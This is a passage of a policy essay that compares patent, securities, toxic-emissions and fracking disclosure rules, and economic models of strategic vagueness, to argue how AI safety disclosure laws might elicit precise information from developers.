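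If this explanation is right, the results are less encouraging for AI safety than they may seem, because the rule worked best on applicants who had little to hide, while those with weak inventions still gained by keeping quiet. A mild disclosure duty might likewise get more detail from developers with reassuring test results than from those with alarming ones.

Under the Japanese rule, examiners could also check for omissions, an advantage that AI laws mostly lack. Examiners search for earlier work themselves, and researchers can score the applicant's list against theirs. Nobody outside an AI company has an independent list of the dangerous things its models did in internal tests.

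The study has no comparison group of applicants unaffected by the rule, so something else that changed in late 2002 could explain part of the result. It also did not directly investigate whether applicants hid earlier work on purpose.

The United States has a much harsher version of this duty, since a court may refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant was dishonest about prior art. Yet American examiners rely little on what applicants send them. Kadowaki and colleagues cite a study of patents issued in 2007, in which Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat found that applicants had supplied only 12.7% of the documents examiners used to reject claims. Applicants usually write their claims to avoid the earlier work they know about, so that work seldom gives an examiner grounds for rejection. The low share therefore doesn't prove that applicants were hiding things. Lampe estimated in 2012 that applicants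 strategically withheld between 21% and 33% of relevant citations, but Kuhn and colleagues later disputed the method and found no significant evidence of withholding.

Applicants may instead disclose too much. In an earlier study, Kuhn and colleagues found that a small minority of American applications had come to supply most of the citations, and that the cited patents had become less similar to the inventions citing them. A harsh penalty for omissions may contribute to this by giving cautious lawyers a reason to include everything. Applicants may even benefit from burying the important documents. Glaeser and Lang cite a 2022 study by Schuster and Valentine, which found that applicants who surrounded relevant citations with less relevant ones were more likely to get their patents. An AI developer could similarly bury important safety information in a 300-page system card.

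### Living samples and court rulings

Some inventions are almost impossible to describe well enough for a reader to reproduce them. For example, if a company finds a useful strain of bacteria in soil, no written description will reliably enable others to obtain the same strain. Patent law lets the inventor deposit a sample in a recognised collection, and under the Budapest Treaty of 1977 a single deposit can support applications in every member country. Once the United States grants the patent, other researchers can order the sample.

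A patent drafter can't make a deposited living sample vague. If the patent claims that the strain produces an antibiotic, a researcher can grow it and check. But the sample doesn't show why the strain works or how to find others like it. These points follow from how deposits work and don't establish how much researchers learn from them in practice.

The outcome of *Amgen v. Sanofi* depended on a similar gap between a few working examples and a very broad claim. Amgen held two patents on antibodies that attach to a protein called PCSK9 and stop it from interfering with the body's removal of cholesterol. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), Amgen had identified 26 such antibodies, but its claims covered potentially millions more. Schwabe's *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023) adds that Amgen gave the three-dimensional structures of only two. For the rest of the claimed antibodies,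 Amgen offered a "roadmap" for finding new ones and a technique for modifying known ones.

Sanofi argued that these methods were little more than trial and error. In May 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Amgen had not enabled everything it claimed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a patentee who claims more must enable more.

IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Ushers in New Era of Enablement Law in Amgen Ruling* (2023) objects that Amgen had disclosed an extraordinary amount. Amgen's expert testified that skilled scientists who followed the patents would be certain to make all the antibodies. That testimony is compatible with Sanofi's complaint, since a procedure can eventually lead to every antibody and still require scientists to do nearly all the work themselves.

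It is harder to say what full disclosure of a broad claim would look like. The Court said that a patent need not describe every version of an invention. But Masur and Ouellette (2025) point out in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law* that most patents also cover devices that add new parts to the invention, so their coverage is effectively unlimited. The Court did not explain how an inventor could enable everything a patent covers.

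The ruling doesn't necessarily make patents more informative, because an inventor can comply by claiming less instead of disclosing more. Fraser, on the legal site SCOTUSblog, expects it to be much harder for most patents on whole classes of things to meet the requirement. If a company in Amgen's position responded by claiming only its 26 antibodies, competitors would have more freedom but would learn nothing new.

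Still, Gorsuch's principle would be sensible for AI safety disclosures. A developer who states that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon should have to provide much more evidence than one who states that the model failed a particular test of that ability. Some developers would then make only the narrower statement, which would at least stop readers from relying on a broad, poorly supported assurance.

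Courts seldom rule on enablement. Allison and Ouellette (2016), in *How Courts Adjudicate Patent Definiteness and Disclosure*, collected 1,144 reported US decisions from 1982 to 2012 on whether patents were clear and taught enough. Of these, 433 concerned enablement, or about 14 a year, while the Patent Office granted millions of patents over the same period. The courts held against the patent in 91 of the 433 (21%), rejected the challenge in 233 (54%) and left a factual dispute unresolved in the other 109.

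Losing a valuable patent is a severe penalty, so even a small risk of it might influence how people draft such patents. But owners rarely sue over ordinary patents, so the drafters of those can mostly ignore the risk. *Examining Patent Disclosures* adds that even when a case reaches court, technical disputes are hard to settle before trial and hard to present as a clear story at trial.

Allison and Ouellette warn against applying their percentages to patents in general, because few patents reach court and not every challenge leads to a reported decision. The figures also can't show whether the threat of losing a patent makes inventors explain more, because all the inventors in the sample faced that threat when they wrote their patents.

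Patent law therefore provides better evidence that examination improves disclosure than that penalties do. The American examiner study and the Japanese reform both suggest that disclosures improve when an official reads them and uses them to make a decision, although the measured gains in Japan were modest. Penalties may work too, but none of these studies isolates their effect. California's SB 53 relies on penalties, the less proven approach, because it exposes developers to fines but does not require any official to read their safety frameworks.

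## Why do firms comply yet reveal little, and does the reasoning fit AI developers?

Patent holders often withhold information, although according to a well-known argument in economics, disclosure laws should hardly be necessary. Firms with good news want people to hear it, so people will assume that a silent firm has bad news. Every firm except the very worst then has a reason to speak. Economists have proposed several explanations for why firms stay silent anyway, and these explanations fit AI developers to different degrees.

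### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument using boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing, or say something vague such as "there are at least six apples", but can't get away with lying because buyers will count the apples later. A seller with seven apples would say "at least seven", since buyers would pay more. A buyer who hears "at least six" can therefore conclude that there are exactly six, and a buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the box is empty, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

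Economists call this process "unravelling". Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, people will guess 2.9 for everyone else. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs, which lowers the guess for the rest to 2.45, and so on until nobody gains by hiding.

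Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman's reports may be extremely vague but never false. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything relevant. Milgrom openly makes the strong assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, as if the statement "I have reported everything I know" could be verified.

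Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer will assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but won't find out what they are. Likewise, if an AI developer runs 50 tests and a regulator has time to study five, the five easiest to find may well be the most reassuring.

Grossman's unravelling argument requires statements that anyone can easily check, such as a diamond's weight. A developer's claim that its model's risks are "acceptable" is much more like a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to check because it's unclear what "best" means. If unravelling worked perfectly for AI, developers with safe models would publish exact results, readers would treat vagueness as an admission, and California would need only its ban on false statements.

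Grossman suggested that warranties could help when quality is hard to check. Buyers can't easily judge how well a factory built a car, but they can tell when it breaks down. A good manufacturer can therefore fully guarantee the car against breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious of a manufacturer that offers less. Warranties would work poorly for catastrophic AI risks. A reckless developer might offer one for years without having to pay, and a catastrophe could bankrupt it before it had compensated everyone.

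### When precision is costly

Unravelling can also stop partway if disclosure is expensive. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed this in 1983 by adding a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument. The cost may come from producing and checking the information. It may also be a proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses when competitors, critics or courts use it.

Suppose each AI developer has a model with a safety level, x, from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), and all levels are equally likely. The developer knows x and can either state it exactly or publish something vague. It wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible, so its payoff is readers' estimate of x, minus a cost, c, if it states x exactly. A cost of 0.2 therefore hurts the developer as much as a fall of 0.2 in that estimate.

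Developers below some cutoff, t, will stay vague. Readers who see a vague statement know that x is somewhere between 0 and t, so on average they guess t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If the cost of precision, c, is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4, and readers treat every vague developer as having a safety level of 0.2. A developer at 0.5 is precise because it gets 0.3 after the cost, more than the 0.2 it would get by being vague. A developer at 0.3 would get only 0.1 from precision, so it stays vague. The cutoff rises with the cost, and nobody is precise once the cost reaches 0.5. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) notes that the cutoff also rises with the cost in Verrecchia's original model.

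Now suppose a law requires every developer to publish a statement but accepts any true statement. The 40% of developers below the cutoff publish vague documents. Readers learn the same thing from these as they would have from silence, so the cutoff stays at 0.4.

Verrecchia's model has no penalty for vagueness, but it is easy to add one. Let q be the expected penalty, meaning the chance that a vague developer is punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. The developer at the cutoff now compares t − c with t/2 − q, which gives:

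t = 2(c − q)

An expected penalty of 0.1 halves the cutoff to 0.2, and an expected penalty of 0.2 leads every developer to disclose precisely. The same expected penalty can come from a small fine that almost every vague developer pays or from a fine ten times as large that a court imposes a tenth as often.

A law that punishes only false statements could make disclosures vaguer. Precise claims are easier to disprove, so such a law mainly raises c, the cost of precision, and has little effect on q. If the legal risk adds 0.05 to c, the cutoff rises from 0.4 to 0.5. California's law reduces this risk by excusing reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer may still have to defend its good faith in court.

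These numbers are only illustrative. The example assumes that safety is a single number, that everyone knows the developer has measured it, that developers never lie, and that readers and courts can agree on which statements are vague. It also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from vagueness, and that precision harms every developer equally. Smith notes that critics of Verrecchia's model often object to this last assumption. The assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because an exact statement will cause more legal and political trouble for a developer whose model gave useful advice on a pathogen than for one whose model gave no useful advice. The penalty would then have to be larger to get precise statements from the developers whose disclosures matter most.

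Managers do seem to avoid precision in roughly this way. Smith cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers sometimes refuse to answer earnings-call questions about amounts of money, places or times, and attributed this to proprietary information. But managers also publish a lot of bad news. Smith reports a 2020 finding by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that they do so more often than models like this can explain. Managers may want a reputation for honesty, or fear that investors will sue them for withholding bad news. AI developers may have similar reasons, particularly if they expect an outside tester or an employee to reveal the problem anyway.

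The harm from disclosure also depends on how competitors would react. Smith distinguishes news that encourages rivals, such as strong demand for a product they also sell, from news that discourages them, such as a technical advance they would struggle to match. Firms tend to hide the first kind and publicise the second.

Tests of dangerous abilities are unusual because different readers can take the same result as good or bad news. A high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator but impress a customer who wants help with difficult programming. A developer might therefore be willing to publish the score, but much less willing to publish how often its safeguards failed.

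### Doubt about what the firm knows

Managers withhold some information even though it would hardly help competitors. Dye (1985) set out to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. As Smith describes the mechanism, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so investors who hear nothing don't know whether the manager is ignorant or hiding something. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass as ignorant.

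In the safety example, suppose precision is free, but one developer in four hasn't measured its model's safety. Developers that know their safety is below one third will then stay silent. They make up a quarter of all developers (a third of the three quarters that know), and their average safety is one sixth. The developers that don't know are another quarter, and their average safety is one half. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they will guess one third for any silent developer, and a developer that knows its safety is just below that gains by staying silent. If more developers hadn't measured safety, the others could hide more bad news.

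Smith doubts that this explains much about earnings forecasts, because a company surely knows something about its own earnings. The explanation fits AI better, because testing for some dangers is immature and outsiders often can't tell which tests a developer ran. In the model, firms are ignorant by chance, but a developer can choose not to run a test, and some may prefer not to if readers accept ignorance as an excuse. A rule requiring particular tests would remove that excuse, but the American laws let developers choose their tests.

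### Readers who do not assume the worst

Unravelling also fails if readers give vague firms the benefit of the doubt. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and they were good at predicting how receivers would react. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

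In that game, a sender who didn't want to tell the truth had to stay silent. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied senders who could be vague instead. They recruited 158 people in Munich to play 15 rounds, with each person assigned to be a sender or a receiver throughout. In every round, the sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5 and sent a message, and the receiver guessed the number. Senders earned more if the guess was high, and receivers earned more if it was accurate.

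In the flexible version of the game, senders could reveal any range containing the true number. For example, a sender with a 2 could say "2 to 5", much as a college ranked tenth might call itself "top 10". In the precise version, senders had to give the exact number or say nothing.

Senders in the flexible version usually gave a range from the true number up to 5. A sophisticated receiver should guess the lowest number in the range, and a naive one will guess the middle. The guesses clustered at those two points, and Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of the receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of the possible range to 1 at the top, the true numbers behind vague messages and silence averaged 0.13, but the guesses averaged 0.25.

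When precision was required, senders with low numbers stopped disclosing. Senders disclosed something in only 51.5% of rounds in the precise version, compared with 75% in the flexible one. Naive receivers still made smaller errors under the precise rule, but the improvement among all receivers was too small to distinguish from chance. It was significant when the researchers counted only the 70% of rounds in which senders followed the best strategy. They reasonably argue that firms will behave more like those senders because they have more experience and more at stake. But the researchers settled on this explanation after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the finding about naive receivers.

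Senders in the precise version of the experiment could always say nothing, whereas a safety law could demand an exact figure and forbid silence. The experiment may therefore understate what such a law could achieve. However, a developer could still avoid disclosing the figure by redacting it or never running the test.

People can comply with a disclosure mandate while making the information hard to understand. Deversi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Jin and co-authors required senders to disclose a number but let them present it as a long sum for the receiver to add up. Senders with low numbers made their sums complicated, and some receivers were fooled because they overestimated their ability to work out the sums.

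Professional readers may be harder to fool than laboratory subjects. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes an analysis of more than 60,000 US earnings calls, in which managers sometimes softened bad news with hopeful, hypothetical talk about the future. Investors reacted more negatively when there was more of this talk, though they saw through it only gradually. Disappointing results could have caused both the talk and the reaction, but the correlation suggests that people with money at stake can learn to distrust vagueness.

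Naive readers make a large difference to the worked example. Suppose half of all readers, a little more than in Munich, assume that a vague developer has the average safety level of 0.5, while the other half reason correctly. With a cost of 0.2, the cutoff rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so most developers are now vague. The expected penalty needed to make every developer precise rises to 0.45, up from 0.2.

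Experience may not solve this problem for AI. The receivers in Munich saw the true number after each round and became more sophisticated over time. An investor who trusts an optimistic forecast usually learns within a few months whether it was right, but someone who trusts a vague assurance about biological weapons may never find out, because catastrophes are rare and a developer that took a serious risk may have been lucky.

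### Patentees and AI developers

Patentees and AI developers have similar reasons to be vague, but the pressures against it differ.

| | Patentee | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from disclosing | A temporary monopoly, if the disclosure is good enough | Compliance and trust, but no extra legal right for a fuller disclosure |
| Who examines the text | An examiner, before the patent is granted | No official routinely in California; the AI Office receives reports in the EU; an auditor checks compliance in Illinois from 2028 |
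| Who reads it | Engineers, researchers and patent lawyers | Rival developers, evaluators, regulators, customers and journalists |
| Main legal risk | Saying too little can cost the owner the patent | A specific promise makes a breach easier to prove |
| Does the firm know the answer? | It usually knows the recipe, but perhaps not why it works | It knows what it tested, but often not how dangerous the model is |

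How much a firm gains from disclosure depends on who reads it. Kong and colleagues argue that patentees who license their inventions need clarity more than those who manufacture them. An AI developer is usually more like a manufacturer, since it sells access to its models and not its safety research. But it might behave more like a licensor if it wanted to sell to a bank or government that refused to buy without detailed evidence of safety. Such customers could do some of an examiner's work if they cared about the same dangers as the public, but a bank may well care more about leaked data than about pathogens.

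AI developers probably have less to fear from competitors than patentees do. A patent is supposed to explain how to make the invention, whereas a test result such as "the model completed 24% of the steps" doesn't tell a rival how to build the model. Details of safeguards are more valuable to rivals, and could also help attackers get around the safeguards. The risk of attack gives developers a legitimate reason to withhold some details that most patentees don't have, but it seldom justifies withholding the number of people in a test or the score that would have stopped the release.

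The difference in legal risk is probably the most important, because patent law imposes some penalty for vagueness, even if courts seldom apply it, while California's law mainly makes precision riskier. New York's demand for detail could add a penalty for vagueness there.

AI developers face one pressure towards unravelling that few patentees do. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the laws require them all to write about the same topics. If four of them publish the score that would stop a release and a fifth doesn't, readers will notice, much as Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. But this pressure would only work if some developers published first, and if all of them were vague about the same thing, comparing them would reveal nothing.

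### Ignorance or strategy?

An honest developer may be vague because its tests are poor. Suppose it tests whether a model would sabotage its users' work, and the results change whenever someone rewords the instructions. The developer may not know how worried to be, and "we have not found evidence of serious risk" might fairly summarize its opinion.

But people can be precise about what they don't know. The developer could write: "The model sabotaged the task in 2 of 40 trials with one set of instructions and 11 of 40 with another, and we don't know why." This is informative even though it doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Scientific uncertainty also can't explain vagueness about facts the developer does know, such as how many trials it ran, when it ran them, which version of the model it used and who approved the release.

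Several results are better evidence of why a developer's disclosures are vague than a single sentence is. If the cause is immature tests, good and bad results from the same test should be about equally vague, whereas a strategic developer should omit details mainly when the results are bad. Readers could check this by comparing a developer's reports on successive models, or its account of a test with the results of outsiders who ran the same one. Regulators can also compare the public document with any confidential version. If only the confidential version gives an exact figure, the developer knew it but may have had a good reason to withhold it from the public.

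Richarson describes a later result of Verrecchia's, from 1990, that firms with more precise information suffer more from withholding it and so disclose more. Poor tests would therefore encourage strategic vagueness as well as honest vagueness, so showing that developers are vaguest where the tests are worst would not be enough to tell the two apart. Better tests should reduce both.

### Five predictions

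If this reasoning fits AI developers, the following predictions should hold. Any of them could be wrong, especially if developers value a reputation for candour more than the models assume.

1. Nearly every covered developer will publish a framework that mentions the required topics, but most frameworks won't connect a named test and a specific result to a definite consequence, such as stopping a release. The prediction fails if most frameworks do this for most of the dangers they cover.

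2. When developers revise their frameworks after the laws take effect, they will loosen or blur more commitments than they tighten. Enforceable promises are more expensive, so developers should make fewer of them. If revisions more often add exact thresholds and duties, then legal risk matters less than the worked example suggests.

3. Model cards will be more exact about what a model can do than about how well its safeguards work, and more exact about tests that outsiders can repeat than about private ones. Equal detail on all of these would count against the prediction.

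4. A developer will give less detail about a test as the results get closer to the level that its own framework treats as dangerous. This is the most direct test of strategic vagueness, and also the hardest to carry out, because readers need another source for the results. The prediction fails if alarming results come with as much detail as reassuring ones.

5. Developers will be more precise when a rule asks for a particular fact, or when an official reads the answer and can ask for more, than when a rule asks for a "summary" or an "approach". It would be wrong if developers volunteered the same facts without such a rule, or if they answered specific questions just as vaguely.

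## Do rules that demand specific facts produce informative disclosures?

A law could require a chemical plant to describe its approach to pollution, or to state how many pounds of benzene it released last year. If the reasoning about costs and penalties is right, the plant will be more precise when it has to give the number. The United States has rules close to both kinds. Since 2005, public companies have had to describe their main risks in their own words. Since 1987, industrial plants have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release. The rules for extracting oil and gas by hydraulic fracturing fall in between, because companies report their chemicals one by one but can keep some of them secret.

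Some of the difference in precision between these regimes comes from the subject of the disclosures rather than the wording of the rules. A plant can measure or estimate last year's emissions, but no company can measure its chance of losing an important customer next year. AI safety involves both facts about what happened, such as test scores, and guesses, such as the probability of a catastrophe.

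### An open-ended duty: risk factors in company reports

In 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told public companies to add a section to their annual reports on "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". Companies did not have to estimate how likely each risk was or what it would cost. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing U.S. Capital Markets and State Competition*, Atkins recalls voting for the rule as a commissioner. He and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what worried managers most.

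Many companies instead wrote things that would be true of any company. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes the 2009 report of the gun maker Remington. The report gave warnings that no evidence could disprove: economic downturns, risks that Remington did not yet know about, and "weather and other Acts of God" that might destroy its warehoused goods.

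Even so, Campbell and colleagues found that risk factor disclosures are informative. They counted risk-related keywords and sorted them by type, such as financial, tax and legal. Companies that already looked riskier wrote more, and wrote most about the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. When a company's risk factor section contained more risk words than expected, its share price tended to fall around the filing date, and investors seemed to treat the company as riskier afterwards.

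Campbell and colleagues conclude that the disclosures are not boilerplate on average, but a count of keywords measures how much a company writes about debt, not whether it writes anything definite. A company with large debts might publish five vague paragraphs on the subject where another publishes one, and investors could learn something from the difference in length alone. This works when there are thousands of companies to compare. It would work much less well for a handful of AI developers. There is also some doubt about whether the good results lasted, since most of the academic evidence on risk factors predates the 2008 financial crisis, as Beatty, Cheng and Zhang point out in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*

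Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity more directly. Their software counted the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, amounts of money, dates and times, then divided the total by the length of the section. A company that named Microsoft as its supplier would score higher than one that mentioned "one supplier". Across 14,865 company reports from 2006 to 2011, risk sections averaged about five such items per 100 words, a lower rate than in the rest of the report. Over those years, the length of the sections grew faster than the number of specific items in them.

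Share prices moved more, up or down, when companies filed more specific risk sections, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of price movement over three days, compared with an average movement of about 4%, and with about 2% more trading volume. Some other lasting difference between the companies might explain this, so Hope and colleagues also compared companies' 2006 specificity scores with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the risk section was mandatory. They found no relationship, which makes that explanation less likely.

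Numbers seemed to matter more than names. When Hope and colleagues split the measure into the two, quantities, especially amounts of money and dates, were clearly related to market reactions, while the relationship for names was not statistically significant. This is some of the best evidence for requiring numbers because it compares companies under the same rule. It is still a correlation, and a company could raise its score by adding uninformative facts, such as the date its headquarters opened.

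Hope and colleagues also studied 627 valuations by analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who publish an optimistic and a pessimistic figure alongside their main one. An analyst who understands a company's risks should give a wider range when the main figure is more likely to be wrong. Hope and colleagues found this pattern for the companies with the most specific risk sections, but did not detect it for those with the least specific ones. Specific disclosures may therefore help experts judge how uncertain to be, which is much of what readers want from an AI developer's disclosures.

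Companies that spent more on research, and so probably had more to lose to competitors, wrote less specific risk sections. Specificity was related to market reactions only among companies that reported no research spending, although for share prices the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research, so they resemble the companies whose risk sections were least informative to investors.

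### Why generic wording survived a reform

A company gains some legal protection by listing every risk it can think of, because investors will struggle to sue over a harm it warned them about. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* compares risk factors to "a free insurance policy".

It also seems safer for a company to copy its competitors' generic warnings than to write its own. Mondaq's *Lengthy Risk Factors* describes a study by Cazier, McMullin and Treu, who examined court decisions from 2005 to 2015 and SEC staff letters commenting on companies' reports. Courts and SEC staff were less likely to criticise standardised wording as inadequate. Although the SEC had been telling companies to be specific, its staff very rarely asked one to remove a generic risk.

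Companies can still be sued over vague disclosures. Credit Suisse paid $70 million in 2011 to settle a lawsuit over its exposure to mortgage-backed securities. According to Campbell and colleagues, the investors' complaint relied heavily on an SEC letter that criticised the bank's disclosures, including its risk factors. Hope and colleagues mention a 2015 lawsuit against the retailer Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its competitor Overstock.

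The SEC tried to reduce generic wording with an August 2020 amendment, explained in *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*. Companies must organise their risks under headings and add a short summary if the risk section is longer than 15 pages. The SEC discouraged generic risks, and told companies that included them to put them at the end under the heading "general risk factors".

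A few companies cut their sections to avoid the summary. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2021) counted 32 large companies that went from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer in the first year. The reform achieved little else. *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) followed 427 large companies for five years. In the fifth year, the average section contained 32 risks and ran 14.3 pages, nearly half a page more than the year before. Nearly a third of the companies used the "general risk factors" heading every year. Some companies put dozens of risks under a single heading, in one case 54.

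The 2020 rule specified a number of pages but not what they had to contain, so a company could comply by trimming sentences or adding a summary, without disclosing any new facts. A rule that limited AI safety frameworks to 20 pages would probably have a similar result.

Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, has suggested publishing a common list of risks that affect most companies, which each company could refer to instead of repeating. He has also suggested protecting companies from lawsuits for failing to mention widely publicised events. Both ideas would reduce the incentive to pad disclosures, but neither would make companies quantify the risks that remain.

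### A fixed unit: pounds of each chemical at each plant

The Toxics Release Inventory is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) public database of toxic emissions. Congress created it in 1986, and no comparable record existed before. Plants that exceed certain thresholds must report how much of each listed chemical they release each year. By 2010 the inventory covered about 650 chemicals and almost 21,000 facilities, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*.

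The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about a company's pollution when its figures were higher. Companies in the inventory also lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. The loss might partly reflect the news that a company was in the inventory at all. The press coverage is better evidence that the numbers mattered, because it increased with the amounts.

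Reporting in a fixed unit lets readers who know little about the subject compare disclosures. A journalist can see from the figures which of two plants released more lead without understanding how either works, and a resident can check whether this year's figure is lower than last year's. They could make neither comparison from descriptions of each plant's "commitment to responsible emissions management."

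Neighbours often already know that a plant pollutes, but not how much. Sanders found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the EPA added more data to the inventory, although earlier research had found that people took no notice. Much the same could be true of AI. Most people who follow the subject know that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards, so a developer that admits this tells them little. They would learn more if the developer disclosed how often it happened in testing.

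The inventory's supporters credit it with large reductions in pollution. Reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, Bui rightly treats the idea that disclosure caused the decline as a common belief that needs testing. Other environmental rules also became stricter during those years, and plants may have changed how they estimated their emissions. The fall in reported emissions is therefore weak evidence that disclosure made the air cleaner.

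The choice of unit also affects what firms have a reason to improve. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a plant judged on total pounds could improve its figures by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one. Similarly, if a law made AI developers publish the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refused, a developer could raise that percentage by adding many easy requests to the test.

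### Precise numbers can be wrong

Plants report their own emissions, and many of the figures are estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Plants had reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always record similar ones.

This comparison is only suggestive, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources. Marchi and Hamilton therefore also used a test based on Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow this pattern, honest emissions reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow it, and Marchi and Hamilton conclude that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of these chemicals.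 The test can't distinguish lying from careless guessing or rounding, but any of these would mislead readers.

Some plants did not report at all. Brehm and Hamilton studied a Minnesota programme that looked for such plants and found many. They tended to be small polluters, so including them hardly changed the totals. The agency can also introduce mistakes or fail to notice them. In 2019 the EPA's inspector general warned that the public data on hazardous substances from sewage treatment works were inaccurate, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

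Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. The EPA's website showed dangerous emissions of cancer-causing pollution in Portland, yet there had been no public outcry or enforcement. A reporter from ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, went to investigate and found that the emissions were not real. The entry would have misled anyone who relied on it, but unlike Remington's warning about the weather, it was specific enough for a journalist to refute.

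A standard format makes such errors easier to find because a computer can search thousands of reports for unusual ones. The EPA's *TRI Data Quality* describes how staff call the facilities with the largest changes since the previous year, and those that report little or no air pollution from chemicals that evaporate easily. A call is a much weaker check than an inspection, but choosing which facilities to call would be nearly impossible if each described its emissions in its own words. California, by contrast, lets each AI developer choose its own tests and layout, so readers often have no comparable results to help them judge whether a result is unusual.

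### Secrecy: the chemicals used in fracking

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by cracking rock with a high-pressure mix of water, sand and chemicals. Since 2011, well operators have reported these chemicals to FracFocus, an online registry run by two organisations of state officials. Reporting was voluntary at first, but many states later made it compulsory. For each well, the operator lists each chemical's name, identification number and maximum concentration. An operator can withhold a chemical's identity by claiming that it is a trade secret.

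Operators used this exemption often. The EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data* (2015) covered more than 39,000 disclosures from the registry's first two years. Operators had withheld about 11% of all ingredient entries, and at least one entry in more than 70% of the disclosures. The higher figure matters more to someone who lives near a well and wants to test their drinking water, because even one withheld chemical means they don't know everything they should test for.

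*Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals Reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) examined about 96,000 disclosures from 2011 to 2015 and found that operators had withheld 16.5% of the chemical information, a higher rate than in earlier years. Operators usually listed each ingredient under the commercial product that contained it, which could help a competitor work out the product's recipe. The withholding rate was about a quarter as high in disclosures that instead gave a single list of everything in the fluid, without connecting ingredients to products.

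The single list shows neighbours which chemicals went into the ground without showing rival suppliers which product each chemical came from. Once the form no longer required operators to link chemicals to products, many had less reason to withhold the chemicals' names. However, a list without products makes it harder to trace a harmful chemical to its supplier.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the format, because operators chose which kind of list to publish, and those that chose the single list may have been more willing to disclose anyway. But the reasoning is sound and suggests that lawmakers can sometimes get more disclosure by asking for slightly less detail. A rule for AI developers could likewise require them to report how often testers defeated a model's safeguards, such as in 7 of 60 attempts, without requiring the exact instructions the testers used.

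### What a fixed list leaves out

How much the public learns from a rule that demands specific facts depends on which facts it requires and who must report them. The Toxics Release Inventory began with manufacturing plants. As Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe, several other heavily polluting industries, which included some of the country's worst polluters, did not have to report until 1998. The public could not see their figures until 2000, 11 years after the inventory's first release.

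An open-ended duty can adapt much faster because no regulator has to add each new risk to a list first. In April 2025, the US government announced sweeping new tariffs. Kingsley and Jaconi checked whether their 427 companies updated their risk factors in the next quarterly report, as they must if a risk has materially changed. Ninety-four did, and 81 of those mentioned trade policy. Such updates can also be informative. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that published them had lower share returns around the filing date than companies that did not.

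However, the other 333 companies reported no changes. Some were no doubt unaffected or had already covered tariffs in their annual reports. Others may have decided that a general sentence about "changes in trade policy" was enough, and the rule gives outsiders no easy way to tell these cases apart.

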